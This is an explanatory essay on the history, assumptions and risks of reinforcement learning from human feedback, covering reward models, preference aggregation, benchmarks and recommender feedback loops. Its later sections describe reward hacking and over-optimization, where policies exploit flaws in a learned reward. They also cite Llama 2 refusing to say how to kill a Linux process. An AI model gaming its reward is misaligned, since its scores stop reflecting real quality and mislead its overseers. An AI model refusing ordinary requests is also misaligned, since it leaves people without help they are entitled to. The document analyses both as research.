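# Nathan Lambert and Thomas Krendl Gilbert on the History and Risks of RLHF

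## How did human preferences become a reward for training AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score any answer, and the first model then learns to write answers that score well. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Developers of leading language models (programs that write text by predicting the next word or part of a word) still use it as one of several training stages.

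Between 2020 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert and the AI ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert wrote a series of papers about what AI systems optimize and who decides it. Both earned their doctorates at the University of California, Berkeley. Lambert went there in 2017 to study microscopic electromechanical devices, switched to AI, and in May 2022 joined Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he says he got little done there until ChatGPT came out. Then a blog post he wrote on RLHF spread widely, and the company had him build a team around it. He worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, from October 2023 until 2026. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) names Trillium Labs as his new non-profit. Gilbert designed his own doctoral programme,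 in machine ethics and epistemology. He later founded Hortus AI, which aims to help local communities take up AI on their own terms, according to his New America profile page, *Thomas Krendl Gilbert*.

Lambert and Gilbert regularly wrote with Sarah Dean, who studies machine learning and control at Cornell, and Tom Zick, who went to law school at Harvard after a doctorate at Berkeley. Gilbert led two papers in 2022. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper published in February, argued that setting up a learning system often amounts to making public policy, and that designers should record their choices in a regularly updated document called a Reward Report. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a template in April. By the time they revised it in March 2023, Aaron Snoswell,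 an Australian computer scientist, had joined the group. Lambert led the historical paper, *Entangled Preferences* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023), published in October 2023. It asked how preferences, which philosophers and economists had argued over for centuries, came to serve as a number for a machine to maximize. They later dropped "Entangled Preferences" from the title, and the paper is now called *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*.

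### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing its next action, to collect more reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) begins with the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, say 65°F, and the only actions are switching the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings. After many trials it learns a sensible policy, such as heating whenever the room is below 70°F.

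An agent receives rewards over time, and these are usually added up as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and counts equally if γ = 1. The designer chooses γ before the agent starts learning, and so decides how much later consequences count.

### From comparisons to a trained model

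A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gave one the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it produced George W. Bush, followed by text about an executive order, an online-gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Developers therefore start by training the model on examples of questions with good answers. The standard method, which OpenAI described in 2022 for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples. RLHF itself starts from the resulting model.

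First, developers collect pairwise preferences. A paid labeler reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. Labelers can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they rated each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Anthropic then reduced these ratings to a winner and a loser before training on them.

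Next they fit the reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it reads a prompt with an answer and returns one number, r. To connect the numbers with the labelers' choices, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as exp(r) turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

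P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each pair, that means lowering the loss, the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1.0, the model's probability for the labeler's choice is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. If the labeler had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.313, and training would have pushed the two scores harder towards the opposite order. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, and a score by itself does not show whether an answer is good.

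The 2023 paper misprints the exponent with the sign reversed, as r_chosen − r_rejected. Training with that formula would teach the reward model to give higher scores to the answers labelers rejected than to the ones they chose. Lambert's textbook has the correct sign, and the paper's argument doesn't depend on the formula.

In the last step the language model becomes the policy. It writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 in the case of InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let it chase the score freely. What they maximize is

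average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is computed by taking the model's current answers, finding how many times more likely each has become since the start of this training, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. An answer that has become twenty times more likely contributes log 20, or about 3.0, which lowers the score by 0.3 points when β = 0.1. A large β keeps the model close to where it began. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and if training pushes the score high enough, the model will produce answers that score well but read badly.

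Standard RLHF leaves out much of ordinary reinforcement learning. A thermostat's action changes the next temperature it measures, but a model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, which comes from a fixed list. The algorithm treats the whole answer as a single action with a single reward, and the discount factor γ is 1.

### Costs, rewards and preferences

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace this procedure to three different ways of putting a number on how well things are going.

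The engineers who design control systems work with costs. A cost function is a formula that somebody writes down, such as the distance from a target or the energy a machine uses in a run. Lambert, in an early post in his newsletter, Interconnects, has in mind smooth "quadratic bowls" with a single lowest point. In the 1950s the American mathematician Richard Bellman gave a general method for problems in which one decision sets up the next. His equation defines the value of a state s as the best total one can get from there:

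V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state. If the next state is random, one averages over the possibilities. Solving the equation for every state gives the best action in each. The guarantee holds for a Markov decision process, a system whose rules stay the same and whose present state contains everything needed to predict the next. A motor or a pendulum comes close to meeting these conditions.

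Multiplying a cost by minus one makes it a reward, so the mathematics carries over, but the number comes from a different source. The word "reward" comes from the psychology of animal learning, including Edward Thorndike's law of effect (an animal tends to repeat what has brought it satisfaction) and B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning. Engineers took up the term "reinforcement learning" in the 1960s. In their version, the agent knows nothing of the reward beforehand and has to find it, which can be much harder than minimizing a bowl-shaped cost. Lambert's example is a pole hinged on a moving cart. Keeping the pole upright is easy to learn because the agent earns some reward for every moment of balance. Swinging it up from below is hard when the reward comes only in a small region near the top, because an agent that never gets there receives no reward to learn from.

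Games suited this approach well, and its famous successes before ChatGPT include backgammon, Atari video games and Go. Success in Go doesn't depend on opinion, because the rules determine who has won. Success for animals doesn't depend on opinion either. The 2023 paper quotes a 2009 article by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto that compares the rewards in a learning system to those that evolution has hard-wired in animals because of their relevance to reproduction.

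Preferences have an older and separate history. The paper starts it with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, which taught that a person deciding what to do should weigh how likely a good or an evil is as well as how great. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, held that all pleasures and pains could be measured on one scale. In an essay published in 1931, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how to calculate numerical values for a person's beliefs and desires from the bets they would accept.

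John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its standard form in the 1940s. They considered a person choosing between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each, and set four conditions on the person's preferences. The person either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them (completeness). If the person prefers A to B and B to C, the person also prefers A to C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). If the person prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery does not change the order (independence). They proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when every outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with Celsius and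 Fahrenheit.

Lambert and colleagues write that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in principle gives a designer "license" to build a function out of preferences. But the theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which RLHF labelers never make, so it justifies less of RLHF than this suggests. A labeler picks one of two texts, and the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to infer the gap between their scores from how reliably people choose one over the other. The size of that gap need not match how much better the preferred text is. For example, almost everyone will prefer the version of an answer with one fewer typing error, but almost nobody cares much about the difference. Training the policy to maximize the average score then trades these gaps against each other, much as if they were von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities.

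The two lines of work were combined only recently. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of an agent playing Atari games, fitted a reward function to the comparisons, and used it to train the agent. By 2019 researchers were doing the same with language models, at first asking labelers to choose among four answers and later between two.

### The move to language

The 2023 paper mainly argues that RLHF took its optimization methods from control theory and applied them in a field where nothing fixes the right answer. An engineer can compute the best behaviour under a motor's cost function, but Lambert and colleagues argue that this is never possible with a model of human preferences. Lambert's textbook illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude and one by ChatGPT. Anyone can check an answer about who is president, but there is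 no such answer to which poem is better. The reward model will still give each poem a number, and training will treat the higher one as success. Papers on RLHF partly hide this change by using "value" both for an estimate of future reward, as in Bellman's equation, and for something people hold dear, as in ethics, often without saying which is meant.

In the newsletter post, Lambert presents the same idea as a history of growing uncertainty. Costs and rewards are both expected to be strict functions, which always give the same number for the same action in the same state, but a person's judgment changes with mood, habit and the comparisons they have already made. As designers moved from costs to rewards to preferences, they defined the problem more loosely each time and kept optimizing, so the result is closer to what Lambert calls a best attempt than to a solution. This was partly a criticism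 of *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, which held that maximizing reward could account for intelligence in general. Lambert argued that if this were true, nobody would have needed preference models.

The claim seems right as a description of how the field came to work this way, though it simplifies the facts. RLHF inherited only part of control theory. Bellman's method is useful when one action affects the next situation, but standard RLHF removes that dependence, and Lambert's own textbook calls the practice "very distinct" from traditional reinforcement learning. RLHF kept the practice of expressing the goal as one number and increasing it, along with the algorithms for doing so. The white paper by Gilbert and colleagues had already found the same problem outside language, in video recommendation, where a company can measure watch time to the second and use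 it as a reward without any learned model of preference. Users presumably do not want to maximize the time they spend watching, so an exact, hand-written reward can be as far from what people want as a learned one. A better distinction is between goals that somebody can check independently of the reward, such as winning a game or keeping a pole upright, and goals that nobody can check that way.

Some of the paper's dates and credits are also imprecise. It credits Ramsey, in 1931, with the first quantitative application of ideas from the *Port-Royal Logic* and Bentham, and Lambert's textbook still repeated this in September 2026. But Daniel Bernoulli was computing expected utilities in 1738. He analyzed a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected payout, but that no sensible person would pay much to play. He assumed that an extra coin is worth less the more one already has, which makes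 the game worth two ducats to a player with no other money and about four to one who owns a hundred. The paper also credits the idea of adding up future utility to a 1960 report by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff on adaptive circuits. That report is known for a rule that reduces the error of a circuit's present output, and Bellman had already published his recursion by 1957.

Neither error damages the main argument, which depends on what happened when the methods were applied to language, not on any date before 1950. But the error about Ramsey obscures a distinction that matters for RLHF. Bernoulli assumed a formula for utility and calculated with it, much as an engineer does with a cost function. Ramsey inferred utilities from choices, as a reward model does, but his method works only if the choices are consistent and come from one person. A reward model learns from the choices of many people,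 who often disagree.

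## Which assumptions does a reward model rest on, and do they hold?

Lambert and colleagues identify ten premises behind training a model on many people's choices. They call four of them assumptions, because an academic field states them openly, and the other six presumptions, because practitioners take them for granted.

| Premise | In plain words | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | People have preferences and goals. | Measurement |
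| Assumption 2 | Numbers can express all of those preferences and goals. | Measurement |
| Assumption 3 | A higher reward means better behaviour. | Optimization |
| Assumption 4 | Some policy earns the highest possible reward. | Optimization |
| Presumption 1 | Training can find that policy with limited data, even in a complicated setting. | Optimization |
| Presumption 2 | A reward is still a good target when preferences shift with time and context. | Measurement |
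| Presumption 3 | Choices between two answers are a good enough basis for human values. | Measurement |
| Presumption 4 | One model can represent many people by combining and comparing their preferences. | Aggregation |
| Presumption 5 | The model's preferences come only from the data collected for it. | Source |
| Presumption 6 | Training absorbs all the collected preferences evenly. | Aggregation |

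Assumption 4 is the safest of the ten. With the penalty β in place, the best policy has an exact formula: the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplied by exp(score / β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training on limited data only approximates this policy, so assumption 1 holds loosely. Assumption 3 is much weaker, because the policy is best only at earning a score, and a policy can keep gaining score after its answers have stopped improving. The other seven assumptions concern the score itself.

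### Can preferences be measured?

The 2023 paper takes its doubts about measuring preferences from economics and philosophy. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people don't always choose what they think is better. For example, a labeler may pick the answer that their employer's guidelines favour, even if they think another answer is better. Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, like a smoker who would rather not want cigarettes. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew added that preferences change over a lifetime, which makes it unclear whether a decision should serve a person's present self or a later one.

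Lambert and colleagues report that a minority of economists think Hirschman's point makes preferences prohibitively difficult to measure. That seems too strong, since a researcher could ask the smoker both questions and record both answers. The harder problem for RLHF is deciding which answer to train on, and developers usually ask labelers only one of the questions.

They also suspected that the labeling interface affects the answers, and that a labeler's standards drift over a long session, although the formula treats every label as independent. They had little data for this in 2023, and cited a dissertation on the aesthetics of early computer interfaces and their own white paper. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert still calls interface design more of an art than a science. He notes that users can think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.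 The number of buttons also matters, because a five-point scale allows a tie and an eight-point scale forces a choice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use saved information about a user, has since provided better evidence. Ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample is tiny, but the researchers took this inconsistency seriously enough to test their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

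In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people scored similar items in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers compared very similar items scored by the same person and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. By that measure, 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

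These are ratings of single items, so they bear only indirectly on pairwise choices. Inconsistency also need not ruin a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats every choice as partly random, and random errors average out with enough labels, though errors that lean one way do not. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm about 13 points lower, and that leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether leaving out these annotators would produce a better reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Presumption 2 therefore looks reasonable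 for ordinary questions of quality and doubtful for contested ones about harm or politics.

Presumption 3 has a further problem, which consistency tests cannot detect. One labeler may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Even if each applies their own meaning consistently for months, the reward model will treat their labels as measurements of the same thing.

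### Can one score stand for many people?

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once. The method must turn any set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking. It must put A above B if everybody does. No single person may dictate the result. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two.

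Reward models don't satisfy the last condition. Suppose that three of five labelers rank A above B above C, the other two rank B above C above A, and they compare every pair equally often. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these results put B about 0.3 above A, even though most labelers prefer A to B, and the reason is that B's wins over C raise its score. Without the comparisons involving C, A would score higher than B. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, cite earlier work that analyzes reward learning as a Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their place in each ranking and also fails this condition.

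Arrow's theorem assumes that the method uses only rankings. The economist John Harsanyi avoided its conclusion by also comparing how much an outcome matters to different people, so that their gains and losses can be added up. Presumption 4 needs such comparisons, but the usual labels do not contain them. A labeler who slightly prefers A's tone and a labeler who thinks A is dangerous each contribute one choice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove an impossibility result for methods that rely on such choices alone, and argue for collecting judgments of how much better one answer is than another. This would help, though "much better" may still mean different amounts to different people.

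Even a reward model that records a disagreement correctly can lead to a policy that ignores it. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer A to B. The fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives

odds of A against B = exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7

so the trained model answers A about 98% of the time. If the starting model had given A only 10% of the time, the trained one would still give it about 86% of the time. Setting β to 1 would preserve the 60–40 split from an even start, but Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty at all, a 51–49 split is enough for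 the minority's answer to disappear, and a perfect reward model would not prevent it.

Training leads to this result if it runs to the end, but developers may stop well before that. Whether the result is a fault depends on why people disagree. If the 40% misread the answers, favouring A works like a majority vote and removes their mistakes. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree 37% of the time in Anthropic's public preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise.

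Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree. They obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets, one of 10,000 pairs of answers and one of 12,000, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even after the researchers set aside slight preferences. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Over 75% involved factors such as length, complexity or a prompt with more than one reasonable reading. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that disagreement is mostly noise.

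Zhang and colleagues found that reward models separated two answers about as sharply when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. When most annotators had called a pair a tie, one leading reward model still gave an average probability of 76% to whichever answer it scored higher. Training on its scores therefore favors one answer even when most annotators preferred neither. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that instructing them to take a group's point of view was not enough to correct this.

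### How well do reward models predict people's choices?

In 2023 Lambert and colleagues cited agreement of roughly 60 to 75% between reward models and people. It is hard to judge a reward model by this figure alone, because if people split 60–40 on a question, even a perfect model will match a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, tested a small open reward model on the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic's public dataset, before and after training it on those same pairs. Its agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. Of the 26% that it still ranked wrongly, 18 points were pairs it had also ranked wrongly before training, and 8 were pairs it had ranked correctly. Faulty labels may explain some of these errors. When the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those that the reward model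 ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times.

The 2023 paper called for proper tests of reward models, and Lambert then led the work on one, *RewardBench* (2024). It consists of prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. It soon became the standard test. But the experiments in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) showed that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

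*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with Lambert as senior author, made the test harder. A reward model must now pick one good answer out of four, mostly on prompts from real users that were not used in earlier tests. Scores fell by about 20 points, and the best model reached 84.1%. One set contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score the right answers about equally and above the wrong ones.

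When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers, their scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The scores predicted the results of RLHF much less well. Across 17 training runs, reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and a high-scoring reward model often did badly if it had started from a different model than the policy, even a closely related one.

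RewardBench 2 leaves most of the ten premises untested by design. Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers because preferences are subjective, a point for which they cite the 2023 paper. A score of 84% shows that a reward model can often recognize a correct or safe answer, but gives little indication of how well the model would represent people who disagree over a poem.

### Do the preferences come only from the data?

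A reward model starts as a copy of a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. Presumption 5 holds only if training on comparisons removes all the biases the reward model inherited from that language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some remain.

Researchers had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Google's Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest and the one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest. The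 researchers found the same difference between the original Llama and Gemma models, before any training on preferences.

They also trained their own pairs of reward models, changing only the base model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early in training but did not close. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and even that did not work for a third family, Qwen. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, and the training experiments used small models, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is uncertain. But presumption 5 is false if it means that the data is the only source. Malik and colleagues found a similar effect on skills, with reward models built on Qwen doing better at mathematics than much larger ones built on Llama.

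### Is a rough proxy good enough?

Jan Leike and colleagues, who made the case for reward modelling in 2018, held that the method is neutral between ethical views, users and legal systems, provided that people supply enough feedback. This is partly right, since a developer can train a reward model on anybody's judgments, and more comparisons do reduce the influence of the base model. But in the 60–40 example, more feedback only measures the split more precisely, and the policy still gives one side's answer 98% of the time. The choice of β and of how to combine people's judgments favours some people over others, however much data there is.

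A better defence is that reward models work. They might work because, as Lambert's textbook explains, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. RLHF raised that average to around 60 with any decent reward model that was well matched to the policy. These gains did not require the labelers' preferences to be stable or the reward model to represent everybody fairly.

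Developers have meanwhile found ways to do without a separate reward model, or without people. Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, turns the formula for the best policy around. If the policy is the best one for some reward, then one can work out that reward from the policy:

reward = β × log(current probability of the answer / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

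The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert and colleagues worried in 2023 that this would hide the values in the model more deeply, though they saw a benefit in having fewer steps that could go wrong. The worry was partly misplaced, since anyone who has both the starting and the trained model can calculate the reward, and RewardBench tests DPO models this way. DPO keeps the same premises about measurement and aggregation, and the 60–40 calculation gives the same result. The dependence on the starting model is now part of the formula, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the reward is unreliable for any answer the starting model was very unlikely to give.

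With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons. It doesn't get tired and costs much less than human annotators, but its judgments reflect its own training, so the question of where the preferences come from arises again. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even where people disagree. According to Lambert's textbook, nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies balance human and AI judgments.

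Verifiable rewards change the argument most, because developers don't need to measure or combine anyone's preferences when a program can check whether a proof is valid or code passes its tests. Somebody still has to decide what to check, but most of the ten premises no longer matter for such tasks. In his 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

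Lambert is harsher about the theory there than he was in 2023. He says that "essentially none" of the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be circular and have too many dimensions for one number to capture. This is a slight overstatement, since people's judgments are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. But Lambert also observes in *The Nature of Preferences* that practitioners mostly use RLHF to improve measured skills, and rarely check whether a model matches anyone's values. If so, many of the assumptions can fail without much harm, as long as the skills improve. This defence is weakest where there is no agreed skill to measure, such as in deciding when to refuse a request or how to discuss politics. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers still rely on preference data for safety training and personalization,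 where people's judgments are also likely to be least stable.

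## What can go wrong when a learned reward is optimized in the world?

A reward model can predict people's choices well and still give the policy bad training signals. The reward model is trained on comparisons of answers that earlier models wrote. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answers that no labeler saw. If the reward model overrates some of those, the policy will produce more of them.

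### Over-optimization and objective mismatch

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how this happens. Asking people to judge the policy at every stage would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for them. It labeled pairs of answers, the researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then they optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a time and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed roughly this curve:

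gain in true score = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler distance from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d reaches 7.4.

In their 2023 history, Lambert and colleagues describe over-optimization as answers continuing to change after the score stops rising. That misses the more dangerous case, in which the score is still rising, so a developer who watches only the score sees nothing wrong.

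Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), treat over-optimization as part of a wider problem they call objective mismatch. Developers choose a reward model for its accuracy on comparisons it has not seen, train the policy until its reward is high, and judge the finished model by benchmarks or users' opinions. These three measures need not rise together. The term comes from robotics research in which a machine learns a simulator of its surroundings and plans with it. The most accurate simulator does not always lead to the best control.

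One of their examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process". They suggest that reward models score phrases such as safety warnings too highly, and that training exploits this. They also criticize using extra computing power to find "stable" training runs, in which the reward climbs steadily, because a climbing reward is not evidence that the answers are improving. Theirs is a position paper and reports no measurements of this. But Malik and colleagues later found the kind of gap it describes, when reward models with quite different benchmark scores produced similarly good policies.

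### Three kinds of feedback

Over-optimization can ruin a model before anyone uses it, but the 2022 papers are mostly about what happens once people are using it. In their white paper, Gilbert and colleagues explain this with an imaginary video app that plays a video when the user opens it and another whenever the user swipes or reaches the end.

In control feedback, the app chooses the next video based on what the user has watched and skipped. The rule it uses can stay fixed. For example, an engineer might have the app play recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. Such an app responds to each user, but it may bore them with one topic and never test whether they would like others.

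When a video app learns from users' behaviour, its rule for choosing videos changes. The app tries out videos, records how long people watch, and updates its policy to increase total watch time. To do this well, it must sometimes show an unfamiliar topic to find out whether the user likes it. Because the app learns its rule this way, responsibility for what it shows is harder to assign. If someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the app learns to offer little else, it is following a rule that neither the designer nor the user asked for.

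Exogenous feedback comes from outside the system as its designers defined it. The video app's designers took the supply of videos as given, but creators notice what the app promotes and change what they make. Suppose a celebrity's face in the preview image at first predicts clicks. Once the app promotes such videos, makers of poor ones add celebrities too, and the face no longer predicts clicks well. Other creators may turn to outrage or conspiracy theories. The app then learns from videos that its own earlier choices encouraged. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case, in which editors write clickbait headlines because a news recommender rewards clicks. They think designers can hardly predict such effects and should keep a record of them instead.

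Gilbert and colleagues wrote that these risks "are not speculative", and pointed to YouTube's reputation as an engine of radicalization. Their evidence was mostly press reports, including a *New York Times* investigation in Brazil, along with an academic audit from 2020. Later research gives the claim less support. In 2023 Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues published a study of the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Views of extremist channels were concentrated among a small group who already held strong racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for them. The study doesn't rule out that the system the press had described radicalized people, because YouTube had announced changes in 2019 to reduce recommendations of borderline videos. But it makes the white paper's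 best-known example weak evidence that optimizing watch time radicalizes people, though the claim about creators doesn't depend on that example.

### Four design choices and their risks

The white paper links four choices that designers make to four risks.

The planning horizon is how far ahead the system considers the effects of its actions. A self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. If the horizon is too long, it may crawl well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles away. Gilbert and colleagues call the risk "inappropriate flow", because a system that plans further ahead needs information from more people and places, and using it may break the norms under which people shared it. The video app illustrates this better than the car does. With a longer horizon, the app could learn from how long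 users linger on a video when they are about to leave, and then show them something to keep them there. Gilbert and colleagues left a fuller analysis of information flow to later work.

Defining the reward brings the risk of reward hacking. In the white paper's example, a designer wants an agent to find its way through a maze and rewards it for being close to the exit:

r = −(distance to the exit)²

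The agent learns to walk around the outside of the maze. Designers can look for such loopholes by removing parts of the reward one at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. But several reward definitions may pass this test and still reflect different ideas of what the task is for.

Designers also leave out signals that would make learning slow or expensive. Tesla decided to rely on cameras alone for its Autopilot driving software, while Waymo's cars also used radar and laser sensors. Gilbert and colleagues criticize Tesla for not documenting how this changed the cars' driving. They also warn that once one company's cars fill a city, the authorities may rebuild the streets around whatever those cars can detect. They call this risk "regulatory capture", a term that normally means an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees. They quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving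 company Drive.ai, who did not want to build AI that could cope with somebody on a pogo stick. Ng proposed working with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate", which would require pedestrians to adapt to the sensors.

The last choice is to train several agents together, which the white paper connects to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people act on it. Its example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US markets briefly lost about a trillion dollars. The crash is a good example of automated systems acting too fast for their supervisors, but it illustrates Goodhart's law poorly because it began with one very large automated sale and no measure had become unreliable. Clickbait, which the white paper mentions in an appendix, is a much better example because clicks became a less reliable sign of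 which stories were worth reading once news feeds ranked stories by predicted clicks.

Clickbait also counts as reward hacking and as exogenous feedback, so the categories overlap more than the pairing of choices and risks suggests. Gilbert and colleagues argue for the scheme and illustrate it with cases, but they did not test it, for instance by checking whether designers who used it foresaw more failures than those who did not. It works better as a list of questions to ask than as a way to predict which failure will occur.

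In the paper that introduced the Reward Report template, Gilbert and colleagues call reward design "a political decision". They mean that an optimized system changes the setting it operates in, which benefits some people and harms others who had no say. Their example is Los Gatos, a Californian town where navigation apps have sent drivers down suburban roads as a short cut. An app that minimized fuel instead of travel time might send them elsewhere. Even if both apps worked perfectly, testing them would not settle which residents should put up with the traffic. The argument is strong for public roads, which people can't easily avoid, but weaker for a home thermostat, whose owner both benefits from the heat and pays for it.

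### Chatbots that learn from their users' reactions

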